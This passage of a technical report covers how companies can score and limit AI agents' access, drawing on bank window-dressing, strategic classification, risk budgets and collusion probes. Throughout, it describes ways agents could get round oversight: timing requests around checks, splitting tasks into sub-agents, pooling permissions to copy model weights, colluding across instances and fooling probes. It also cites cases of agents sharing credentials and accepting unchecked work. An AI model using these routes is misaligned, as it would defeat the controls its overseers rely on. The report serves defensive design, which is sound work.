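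Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, such as national levies based on year-end figures, so Behn and colleagues also compared banks close to a step with other reporting banks. The year-end fall was about 8 basis points larger for the banks close to a step, which a levy wouldn't explain. The fall was also larger for banks that did more business in repos, short-term loans secured by assets such as bonds. Repos often last only one night, so a bank can stop them quickly. The estimate may be too low, because cuts that a bank makes at the end of every quarter don't show up in quarterly data.

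In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found a similar pattern in a worldwide sample. Systemically important banks cut the relevant year-end exposures by roughly twice as much as other banks, then reversed the cuts early in the next year. The reversal suggests that the banks were gaming the score, since lasting cuts would have been an improvement.

*Global systemically important banks* (2024), from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed replacing most year-end figures with averages over the year, preferably of daily values. Suppose a bank scores 140 for most of the year and cuts its score by 11.6, to 128.4, for the last two weeks. It would avoid the extra capital requirement if scored at year-end, but with daily averaging it would score 139.6 and have to hold the extra capital.

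The International Banking Federation (2024) opposed daily and monthly averaging because of its cost and operational difficulty. Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, argued that the evidence of window dressing was not robust. All of these groups represent firms that would have to do the extra reporting, and the studies by Behn and colleagues and by Pliszka and Schlam both suggest that window dressing does occur. The Basel Committee still used year-end data in its 2025 assessment, but on 16 October 2026 it published final amendments to address window dressing (Basel Committee, 2026).

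The 2024 proposal also includes a warning that if banks report daily averages for some inputs and monthly averages for others, they may do their window dressing in the monthly ones. Likewise, if a company tracks computing continuously but checks access to the weights only once a day, agents have more reason to time their requests for the weights around that check.

Averaging doesn't transfer well to agents. It works for banks because a bank that window-dresses looks small for only a few days and is large, and could fail, during the rest of the year. E has dangerous access for a few minutes and none for the rest of the day, so averaging almost erases that access from its score. At one gigabit per second, copying a 30-gigabyte file of weights takes about four minutes, and the copy still exists after the access ends.

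The size of the effect doesn't transfer to agents either. A bank has to give up real business to lower its score by 11.6 basis points, whereas an agent may be able to return a permission in seconds and get it back as quickly. But a bank has staff who study the rules, and it faces the same assessment every year, while many agent instances will finish their work before they learn when scoring happens. A developer who deploys agents every day is probably more like a bank than any single instance is.

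### Five ways to score the same access

The company can score E in at least five ways. One uses *eligible access*, meaning everything the system would grant the agent if it asked.

| What the company scores | E's score | What this rewards | What this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A snapshot at midnight | 0 | Holding nothing at midnight | Access at any other time |
| The daily average | 0.125 | Returning access quickly | Harm that takes only minutes |
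| The daily peak | 6 | Never holding dangerous permissions together | How long and how often the agent holds them |
| Eligible access | 6 | Giving up the right to ask | Whether the agent ever asks |
| Held access plus each new request | 4, then 6 | Asking for less, or returning one permission before asking for another | What builds up over many requests |

The average can rank agents in the wrong order. An agent that has only internet access, but has it all day, averages 1, eight times E's score, although it has neither the weights nor a machine to run them on.

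The peak is right for E as described, but not if E copies the weights to its own files and returns its permission to access them before requesting computing, because its held access then never scores more than 4. The company can correct this by treating the weights as still held until it deletes the agent's files, much as it should treat a credential that an agent has already read. The company also learns the peak only once the agent has had the access, which is too late to prevent anything.

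Eligible access is available in advance and doesn't depend on timing. It is most useful where the system approves requests automatically, because just-in-time access then hardly limits the agent, though it still limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. If a person reviews each request and refuses some, eligible access is harder to define, and counting everything the agent might get overstates the risk. Eligible access also stops being useful for ranking if the eligibility rules are too generous. For example, if all five agents in the fleet may request any of the four permissions, all five score 10.

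Scoring each request lets the company act before E has both permissions. E's request for computing power gets a score of 4 and goes through. Its request for the weights would bring the total to 6, so the system sends it for review. Surapani and colleagues go further and argue for checking authority at every tool call, since a broad credential granted at the start is weak evidence that a particular action is allowed. They also list limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. An agent can make a hundred requests that are each acceptable and still do something the company would not have approved as a whole.

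To stop agents from starting copies, the company should therefore score each request together with what the agent already holds or has kept. It can use eligible access to review an agent's setup before the agent starts work. The daily average may still help estimate how much a stolen credential would be worth, but the company shouldn't use it to decide whether an agent can have the weights.

### A risk budget for each task

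*RATION*, the access-control design that adds up risk during a task, is one way to deal with requests that are acceptable separately but not together. *RATION* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. A hidden instruction in a log file could make the agent restart the service so often that it never becomes available, even though each restart is within the rules.

The system keeps three running totals for each task:

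- the number of tool calls
- the number of calls that change data or involve a third party
- the number of tokens, which are the pieces of text that a language model processes.

The monitor sets the threshold for each total from past runs of similar tasks without attacks, using the 95th percentile by default. If a call would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. If a call would break a limit that the user stated, such as a maximum number of emails, the monitor blocks it.

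None of the three totals measures access. Reading the model weights and reading a calendar each count as one call. To budget access, a company would need a different unit, such as the points an agent holds multiplied by the minutes it holds them. E would use 6 × 30 = 180 point-minutes a day.

The researchers tested *RATION* on four prompt-injection benchmarks. They set the thresholds using four-fifths of the tasks, tested the system on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every task. The table compares agents without a defence to agents with the system.

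| Benchmark | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The largest loss in ordinary work, 5 percentage points on AgentDyn, is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. Some of the 13 other defences stopped more attacks on DTap or AgentDyn, but they also stopped much more legitimate work. One defence, which removes tools the agent doesn't seem to need, cut successful attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

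Most of the protection did not come from the thresholds based on past runs. The researchers added the system's rules one type at a time, and on AgentDyn the rate of successful attacks fell as follows:

| Rules in force | Successful attacks on AgentDyn |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 22.4% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 9.1% |
| Also a list of tools that similar tasks used | 5.9% |
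| Also thresholds based on past runs | 1.4% |

The last step also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, it didn't change the rate of successful attacks. Running totals therefore seem to help most when somebody has specified what the total should be. A company that wants an access budget should probably start with an explicit limit for each kind of task, such as 30 minutes with the weights, and use past behaviour as a secondary check.

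Another test involved no attacker, which makes it more relevant to an agent that works around obstacles by itself. The user asked for a particular web page that was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as trying addresses the user hadn't asked for. The best of the other defences reduced this to 25.0%, and *RATION* reduced it to zero. The researchers tried only two such scenarios, but the result suggests that limits on a task can restrain an agent that is merely persistent.

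### Exhausting, saving up or resetting the budget

An agent could also treat the budget itself as an obstacle and manage its use of the budget to stay under the limit. The researchers tested a different threat, in which attackers who knew how the system worked tried to hijack the agent and kept revising their hidden instructions. On the telecom tasks, the most successful of these attacks worked 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the standard attack. Most of the successes relied on altered tool descriptions, and restoring the originals lowered the rate to 1.2%.

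An agent that exhausts its budget under *RATION* can continue after a pause. The monitor raises the threshold by half after each pause so that it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity. A threshold of 20 calls rises to 30, 45, 67.5 and, after four pauses, about 101. This makes sense for a hijacked agent, because the pause may be enough to return it to the user's task. An agent that exceeds the threshold because its own task seems to require it has less reason to change course, and can usually continue by proposing the same call again.

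For dangerous permissions, the company should make the limit final or require a person to approve any extension. The designers suggest human approval for systems where a user is present. A final limit can do damage if it stops an agent halfway through changing a database, but the company can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for undoing unfinished work.

An agent can't directly save up unused allowance, because the totals start at zero for each task. A company that designs its own budget should also prevent carryover. If E could carry over its daily 180 point-minutes, after seven idle days it could hold both computing and the weights for four hours.

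An agent could still raise its future thresholds by doing unnecessary work now, because the thresholds come from past runs. With 100 past runs, the 95th percentile is the 95th-lowest value, so six runs with extra calls could raise it. With fewer than 20 runs, the system uses the highest value, so one such run could raise it. Using the 80th percentile would increase the number needed from six to 21 in every 100. In the researchers' tests on AgentDyn and the telecom tasks, using the 80th percentile changed the rate of successful attacks by less than half a percentage point and didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed. The company can also calculate thresholds using only runs that somebody has reviewed, or only runs from before the agents could have known about the budget.

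Resetting the budget is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose E's budget is 180 point-minutes per calendar day. E could hold both permissions from 23:30 to 00:30 and stay within the budget on both days. Continuously counting use over the previous 24 hours, instead of resetting at midnight, prevents this.

*RATION* resets the budget with each new task. It treats the request that starts a task as trusted, which is reasonable when a person writes it, but an agent that splits up its work writes the requests for its sub-agents. If each of those requests counts as a new task, splitting a job into four gives it four budgets. A request that fits no known type of task also gets every available tool and the highest thresholds of any type, so an unusual description could loosen control. A company can close both gaps by counting all sub-tasks against the budget of the person's original request,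 and by giving unfamiliar requests the lowest thresholds until someone has reviewed them.

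## Scoring access spread across cooperating instances

Counting every sub-task against one budget treats several instances as a single unit. A company that scores access must also decide whether to do this, because a limit on each instance doesn't limit what the instances can do together. In the fleet of five, C has computing (4 points), and D has the model weights (2) and internet access (1). Their scores of 4 and 3 are both under the limit of 6, but together they have the same access as A, so their pooled score is also 7.

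### Permissions that are sufficient only together

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives a small example with the same structure. One agent contributes the digits 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Checking either contribution alone would reveal only two harmless digits.

The pooled score counts each permission once, however many instances hold it. Adding C's score to D's gives the right answer because they share no permissions. Adding A's score to D's gives 10, which is too high because A already holds every permission D has.

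Pooling also repeats the false alarms that the points produce for single agents. Among the pairs without A, three reach the limit: B and C with 7, C and D with 7, and B and D with 6. Only C and D together hold both computing and the weights, so the other two pairs are false alarms.

Improving how single instances are scored can't solve this. C has the same access whether or not D exists, so a score based only on C is the same either way. Such a score must either flag every agent that has access to computing resources or miss C and D.

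*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about separate runs of one agent. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for busy periods affect the times it offers. Suppose the same times are free in two runs, but one busy period is a confidential interview in the first run and an ordinary meeting in the second. If the assistant offers different times, the reason has affected its answer, yet neither run looks wrong by itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation of this kind. Nine language models approved almost all the actions when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs. The proof doesn't cover groups of agents, but a score for single instances also misses violations that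 are visible only when instances are compared.

A company can instead list the groups of instances that could cause a given outcome. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looks for *minimal sufficient coalitions*, groups that can bring about an outcome together but couldn't if any one member left. Judged by the access its instances hold, the fleet has two such groups for starting a copy of the model: A alone, and C with D. For sending out stolen credentials, which requires access to the credential store and the internet, the groups are A with B, and B with D.

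From these groups, Chen and colleagues calculate how much authority each participant has. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal group that includes participant p and can bring about outcome x, then over n outcomes

a(p) = (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x).

An outcome adds 0 if no minimal group for it includes p.

| Agent | Starting a copy | Sending out stolen credentials | Authority, a(p) | Points for held access |
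|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 7 |
| D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 3 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D comes second here, although C has more points. The list of groups also helps the company decide what to remove. If A loses the weights, every remaining way of starting a copy involves D, so the company could prevent them all by taking the weights from D as well. But the measure counts both outcomes equally and shows only what is possible, not how likely it is. It also assumes here that any two agents in the fleet can cooperate, which the company has to check.

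### Five units to choose from

The company could score each instance separately, or pool instances that have the same owner or run the same model. It could also pool a *task tree*, which is the instance that received a person's request plus every sub-agent created to carry it out. The broadest choice is to pool any instances that share credentials or communicate.

| What the company scores | Records it needs | What it misses | Whom it wrongly groups |
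|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | That instance's permissions | C and D together | Nobody |
| All of an owner's instances | A current owner for every instance | Cooperation between teams | One person's unrelated projects |
| All instances of a model | The model each instance runs | Cooperation between different models | Unconnected users of the same model |
| A task tree | Which instance created which, back to the original request | Instances that meet while working on separate requests | Sub-agents that never exchange anything |
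| Linked instances | Shared credentials, messages and storage | Links that nobody logs | Everyone who uses a common service |

Scoring by owner deals with the developer who splits one agent into three to stay under the limit, since all three still belong to that developer. But the list of owners is hard to keep complete. Biometric Update reports that people can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials. Some agents may therefore have no owner on record.

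If all five agents in the fleet run the same model, scoring by model gives them a pooled score of 10, even if they can't exchange anything. *Deny Without Disabling* points out that agents with the same model weights don't necessarily share any context. Scoring by model is more useful when the company has found a fault in a model and wants to know how much access that fault could affect.

The software that creates sub-agents can record a task tree automatically. Scoring the tree catches an instance that lowers its own score by passing a permission to a sub-agent. It would have missed the agents in the July 2026 incident, which had separate tasks and used a message board to share credentials.

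A pooled score can also stay the same while a task tree grows. Chen and colleagues found that new assistants created by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inherit the main assistant's permissions, so each can do on its own whatever the main assistant can, which they call *replication*. Fifty copies of C would still have a pooled score of 4, because they hold only one kind of permission, but if each has its own quota, they could start fifty times as many machines as one copy. The company therefore needs to add up quotas as well as pool permissions.

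The task tree is probably the best starting point for everyday limits, because its records are simple to keep and it covers the easiest way to move access between instances. The company can then check linked instances for the few combinations it considers dangerous, such as access to both computing and the model weights. It doesn't need to score every possible group, and doing so would be impractical because five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, and fifty can form about 10¹⁵.

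### How loose links merge a fleet

Of the five units, only linked instances can catch C and D if the two have different owners, run different models and work on separate requests. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a link. Suppose the company runs 1,000 instances and links any two that have used the same credential, opened the same file or exchanged a message. If links are random and each instance averages 0.5 links, the groups stay small. With an average of two links, about 80% of the instances are in a single group, and with three, about 94%.

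That single group would hold almost every permission in the fleet, so its members would all have nearly the highest possible score, and reviewers would have no way to rank them. Real links are often more concentrated than random ones, which makes the problem worse. A single log store that every instance can read and write would link them all, as would a credential like the one that many of OpenAI's workloads shared until early July.

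If the company stopped counting the log store as a link, the scores would fall even though the instances could still exchange things through it. The company would in effect be gaming its own score. If it instead gives each task a separate area of the store, it removes the link itself, and the lower scores are correct.

The company can also consider what a link can carry. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying a 30-gigabyte file of weights would take about 35 days, so a slow message channel hardly helps D pass the weights to C, but sending a password takes a fraction of a second. The company can discount slow links for large files, but it should discount them for credentials only if each credential works solely for the instance that received it.

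Another choice is whether to count all the links that instances could use or only those they have used. Counting possible links is better for finding services that the company should divide up, because it doesn't depend on anyone having misused a link yet. Links already in use are fewer, so they are more helpful for deciding which groups to review first. A link should count as long as either instance still has something it received from the other.

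### Planned cooperation, emergent cooperation and identical choices

Instances can cooperate because someone planned it, as when a coordinating agent divides a job among sub-agents. The task tree usually records the plan, so the company can calculate the pooled score before the job starts and assign the parts to instances whose combined access stays under the limit.

Cooperation can also arise during the work, as it did on the message board in July. The company then has no plan that it can score, so it has to look for new links between agents while they are running. These links can cause trouble even if no agent has a harmful aim. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent's false statement can spread when others accept it and repeat it to one another.

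Copies of one model may also make the same choice without communicating. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) classes agents as colluding only if they have communicated, at least indirectly, and then act harmfully. If they simply make the same choice, it classes them as coordinating. Instances that exchange nothing can't combine C's computing with D's weights, but their effects can still add up, as when fifty copies each decide to keep a virtual machine running. The company should therefore measure pooled permissions for instances that can communicate, and add up quantities for isolated copies.

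When copies make identical choices, a rare failure can also involve many of them at once. Suppose each of fifty copies has a 2% chance of keeping a machine it should have returned. On average one copy does so, whether or not their choices are related. If the choices are independent, the chance that ten or more do it is less than one in ten million. If the copies always choose alike, there is a 2% chance that all fifty do it.

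Real copies probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) invited instances of Qwen3-14B to collude in a committee vote and told them that the decision was theirs. Of those whose choice was clear, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. This shows that the same model doesn't always make the same choice, but it isn't a direct test of isolated copies, because the instances worked on different cases and many could exchange private messages.

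### Detecting collusion from activations

When the company can't see the links between instances, it might look for signs of cooperation in the agents themselves. Monitors that judge one instance at a time can miss harm divided among several, unless the defender knows which instances belong together, according to research by Makins and colleagues that Mohsin and Rahman cite. Rose and colleagues therefore combine evidence from a whole group. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to score how much each agent resembles a colluder. Some of their methods use the highest score in the group, while others compare the top scorers with the rest.

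In their benchmark, NARCBench, the researchers train the probes on committees of four agents that vote between two options. In half the runs, some of the agents have instructions to steer the vote secretly. On this task, the probes separated colluding groups from honest ones perfectly for all four models tested, with an AUROC of 1.00. On a blackjack task that wasn't used in training, in which one agent hid the card count in casual conversation, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00.

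The results were much weaker for collusion with a different structure, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. With a threshold that allowed false alarms for 1% of honest groups, the best method caught only 38% of colluding ones. At those rates, a company monitoring 10,000 groups, ten of them colluding, would flag about four colluding groups and 100 honest ones. NARCBench has at most a few dozen honest runs of this kind, so the 1% rate is uncertain.

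Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on unprompted collusion. Pairs of agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted the work anyway. The five methods had AUROCs from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.73. Only two of the 229 cases contained any written reasoning about colluding, and some of the others may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

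Mohsin and Rahman argue that such probes mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude. In NARCBench, every colluder received that instruction and no honest agent did, so they added agents that received it and refused. A probe trained in the published way couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Including refusers in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00, but it fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input.

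The activations do seem to contain some trace of the decision. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on the agents that had chosen freely, and it still scored 0.73 after the same removal. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts with false alarms on 1% of honest groups. Reading the public conversation was less useful, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the chosen option before the vote. Even a monitor given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at the same false alarm rate.

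Another difficulty is that agents may know about the probe. Mohsin and Rahman report that when Das and colleagues warned colluders that a probe was watching, the probe ranked agents almost as well as before but caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold. A company that uses such a probe would need to set its threshold using agents that know about the probe.

Even this method is unavailable when the agents belong to different companies. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of suppliers whose agents secretly agree who will win each contract. The platform's operator can't look inside the suppliers' models, so it has only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. Ghanem proposes a detector based on those records but has not yet measured how well it works.

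For a company's own fleet, pooled access is a firmer basis for the score than a probe. The company can read its agents' instructions directly, so a probe that mostly detects instructions adds little. If C and D can exchange what they need, they can start a copy whether or not they intend to. A probe may still help reviewers decide which of several high-scoring groups to look at first.

### When one agent's gaming affects another

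The research on strategic classification described so far treats each applicant's response to a rule separately. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds the effects applicants have on one another. It starts from an earlier example in which a university gives credit for the number of books in an applicant's home. Parents can game this by filling an attic with unread books, but if every parent does so, the price of books rises. Similarly, a bank may treat a few inflated loan applications as oddities, but many could lead it to tighten its checks on everyone.

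In their model, an agent i with true features xᵢ can present changed features x′ᵢ. Its utility is

uᵢ = f(x′ᵢ) × g(xᵢ) − c(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) − Tᵢ.

Here f is the rule's score, g is how much the agent gains from a good score, and c is the effort of changing its features. Tᵢ is the *externality*, the total burden that other agents' changes place on agent i. Hossain and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. They prove that exactly one exists, and that it can be calculated efficiently, if effort grows with the square of the change, any two agents burden each other equally, and the total burden is a smooth, convex function of the changes.

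Suppose k agents each choose an amount of gaming, m, between 0 and 1, and more gaming makes an audit of all of them more likely. Let each agent's utility be

uᵢ = 2mᵢ − mᵢ² − 0.1 × Σ (mᵢ + mⱼ)²,

where the sum covers every other agent j. At the equilibrium all the agents choose the same amount, and another small increase would neither help nor hurt any of them. This gives 2 − 2m − 0.4(k − 1)m = 0, so m = 2/(2 + 0.4(k − 1)).

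| Number of agents | Gaming by each agent | Total gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 4.6 |

Each agent games less as the group grows, but the total keeps rising. A designer who looks only at the average agent would think the problem was shrinking. If one coordinating agent chose for all fifty, it would account for the burden each places on the others, and total gaming would fall to about 2.4. A planned group could therefore be harder to notice than fifty agents acting separately.

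Cooperating agents can also make gaming easier for one another, for example when one finds a route that the score doesn't count and tells the rest. The conditions for a single equilibrium may then fail. Suppose two agents can each spend 1 unit of effort on arranging a handover of permissions, and each gains 3 only if both do so. If neither tries, an agent that started trying alone would lose 1. If both try, each gains 2 overall and has no reason to stop. Both situations are stable under the same rule, so the designer can't predict from the rule alone which will occur. Testing agents one at a time would reveal no gaming, so the company also needs to test them in groups that can communicate.

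### Split cash transactions and separation of duties

US law has long dealt with people who split cash transactions to stay under a limit. Banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under the *aggregation rule*, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Three deposits of $4,000 therefore count as $12,000, even if three different people bring the money. A separate law bans *structuring*, which means dividing transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal.

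The aggregation rule depends on the total and on whom the transactions are for, regardless of why they were divided. The ban depends on purpose, so it can cover someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report, even though the aggregation rule doesn't combine those two deposits.

For agents, a company should copy the aggregation rule, because an agent's purpose is hard to establish and doesn't change what the pooled access could do. The phrase "by or for the same person" corresponds to the task tree, which traces sub-agents back to the original request. A ban on splitting makes more sense for developers, because they can understand it and the company can ask them why they split an agent in three. The comparison is limited, however, because permissions don't add up the way cash does. Two deposits of $6,000 always make $12,000, but two agents with the same permission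 may be able to do no more than one could alone.

*Separation of duties* is a security principle that divides access for a sensitive task among at least two people, so that none of them can complete it alone. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a bank employee who handles a complaint can request compensation for the client, but a payment reviewer has to approve it. Giving computing to C and the weights to D could be separation of duties too. This division lowers the risk if D would refuse an improper request from C, or if the company prevents them from exchanging anything. If D hands over the weights whenever C asks, the division lowers both scores without lowering the risk.

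Whether the second participant is necessary depends on the system's settings. Chen and colleagues tested coding agents on 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. When Codex had to ask for approval, it could bring about 597 of them, but 279 of those required a reviewer to agree. With full access, it could bring about all 599 alone, so the setting barely changed what the system could do but removed the need for anyone else's agreement.

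If more than one person or agent can approve an action, the company also has to state whether the action needs all of their approvals or only one. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, warns against letting a system assume that one is enough. Otherwise, a group of agents working for three departments could use whichever department's permission is easiest to get.

A required reviewer may still add little protection. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, however careful or independent, and they note that people approve most permission requests. A reviewer that runs the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. If the agent proposes a harmful action 5% of the time and an independent reviewer misses 5% of those, 0.25% of actions are harmful and go through. If the reviewer misses every mistake the agent makes, the figure stays at 5%. The company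 can test the reviewer by giving it harmful requests that the agent was willing to make and counting how many it refuses. If it refuses almost none, the company should score the agent as though it could act alone.

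## Choosing weights, limits and disclosure when agents respond to the rule

Counting reachable, temporary and pooled access makes a score harder to game, but agents can still respond to whatever the company counts. The company must allow for this when it decides how many points each permission gets, where to set the limit, and how much to tell its agents. Economists and computer scientists have studied these choices for lenders, universities and spam filters. Most of their results are theorems about idealised agents, and few researchers have tested them on language models.

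### How a fixed score loses its value

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies mathematically how the correlation between a measure and the true goal changes as somebody optimises the measure harder. If very large differences between the two are common enough, further optimisation may become useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harm it (the strong form).

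Suppose a developer can set up an agent in 100 ways and picks the lowest-scoring setup of those they try. For 99 of the 100 setups, the score is at least 3 and within a point of the true risk. The other setup scores 0, but its true risk is 10 because the agent can reach everything through a route the score doesn't count. A developer who tries five setups at random has a 5% chance of picking the dangerous one, while a developer who tries all 100 is certain to pick it. Trying more setups raises the chance of picking the dangerous one, even though the score is equally accurate in both cases.

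A limit can also do harm while lowering what it measures. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models people who write with a language model and face a detector that flags text with too much of one attribute, such as words typical of AI. In the paper's model, the detector never increases the attribute, but it leads some people to use the language model more, because they can edit out the flagged words afterwards, and leads others to produce worse text. Similarly, a score that counts cloud keys might lead developers to have several agents share one service account, which would lower the scores but make it harder for the company to trace an incident to one agent.

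Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them.

| Kind of failure | How it happens | Example with access |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the best-looking cases are partly lucky | The company lets its ten lowest-scoring agents work unsupervised, and some scored low only because the records missed a permission |
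| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Between 3 and 7 points, fewer permissions mean less risk, but an agent at 0 may do all its work through a service that the score doesn't count |
| Causal | The measure and the goal move together, but changing one doesn't change the other | Agents with many permissions have more incidents because they get the hardest tasks, so removing permissions they never use lowers scores but not incidents |
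| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | An agent near the limit passes its computing permission to an uncounted sub-agent |

The regressional kind is the easiest to correct, because the company can expect agents chosen for their low scores to be somewhat riskier than they look, and adjust for this. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since the change can be sudden. The adversarial kind requires the company to predict how agents will respond.

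### A game in which the scorer moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this problem as a game with two players. The scorer publishes a rule, f, which accepts some features (+1) and rejects others (−1). An agent with features x sees the rule and may change its features to y, at a cost of c(x, y). It chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected agent changes its features only if reaching an accepted set of features costs less than 2. The scorer knows these costs and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after the agents have responded, judged against their original features. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. A company that just fits a rule to past records assumes that agents' features will stay the same once the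 rule is in force.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best rule when costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. A company with a single score from 0 to 10 can try every limit, so these results matter mainly when it is choosing weights for many permissions.

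Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much each change would hurt a spammer. Removing a link to malware, for example, hurts a lot because the message no longer serves its purpose. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even with only a small amount of gaming and with errors in these estimates. Giving up a permission it needs for its task would similarly hurt an AI agent, but hiding that permission may be easy.

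### Where to set the limit

An agent's *true score* is the score it would get if the company could see all its access. Suppose the company wants to review every agent with a true score of 6 or more. A *hidden point* is one point's worth of access that the agent still has but its score no longer includes. Staying below the limit adds 1 to an agent's payoff, and each hidden point subtracts 0.4.

With the limit at 6, an agent truly at 6 can avoid review by hiding one point, which loses it 0.4. An agent at 7 can do so by hiding two, which loses it 0.8. Both losses are smaller than the gain of 1 from avoiding review, so both agents hide points. An agent at 8 would have to hide three points and lose 1.2, so it doesn't.

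| True score | With the limit at 6 | With the limit at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below the limit | Below the limit |
| 4 | Below the limit | Flagged unless it hides one point |
| 5 | Below the limit | Flagged unless it hides two points |
| 6 | Hides one point and avoids review | Flagged |
| 7 | Hides two points and avoids review | Flagged |
| 8 | Flagged | Flagged |

Lowering the limit to 4 catches every agent at 6 or more, because even an agent at 6 would have to hide three points to avoid review. But it also flags agents at 4 or 5 that hide nothing. These low-risk agents would find it worthwhile to hide the one or two points needed to avoid review, so the lower limit gives the right result for them only if they hide some of their access.

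Agents also can't hide real permissions one point at a time. Agent C in the fleet of five has only computing, which is worth 4 points, so it must hide all four or none. It would lose 1.6 by hiding them, so a limit of 4 flags C even if C responds in its own best interest.

More generally, if the gain is g and the agent loses k for each point it hides, it will hide at most h points, where h is the largest whole number for which h × k is less than g. To catch every agent whose true score is 6 or above, the company has to set the limit at 6 − h. In the example, h is 2, so the limit is 4.

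If hiding costs only 0.05 per point, h is 19. The four permissions in the fleet add up to 10 points, so any agent could show a score of 0 for at most 0.5. No limit can then separate dangerous agents from safe ones. The company would have to review every agent or accept that any of them could avoid review. In this example, a useful limit exists only if hiding a point costs at least a sixth of the gain.

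### Making hiding more expensive

When hiding takes little effort, the company can try to make it less worthwhile instead of changing the limit. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the game. An agent that fakes a feature faces the effort of faking it plus an expected loss of p × Δ, where p is the chance that an audit detects the fake and Δ is how much worse off the agent is if caught than if accepted. It fakes the feature only if this total is less than both the gain from acceptance and the effort of qualifying honestly.

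In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income for 0.3, or fake a report of assets for 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1, and Δ is 2. With a 5% chance of detection, audits add 0.1 to the cost of faking, so faking assets still costs the least, at 0.3. With a 40% chance, audits add 0.8, so faking costs at least 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

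The same calculation applies to an agent at 6 that can hide a point for 0.05. If Δ is 2, the company needs 0.05 + 2p ≥ 1, which means detecting at least 47.5% of hiding. If the agent can also permanently give up a permission it no longer needs, at a cost of 0.3, the company needs only 0.05 + 2p ≥ 0.3, which means detecting at least 12.5% of hiding. Making it easy to give up access could therefore greatly reduce the auditing the company needs.

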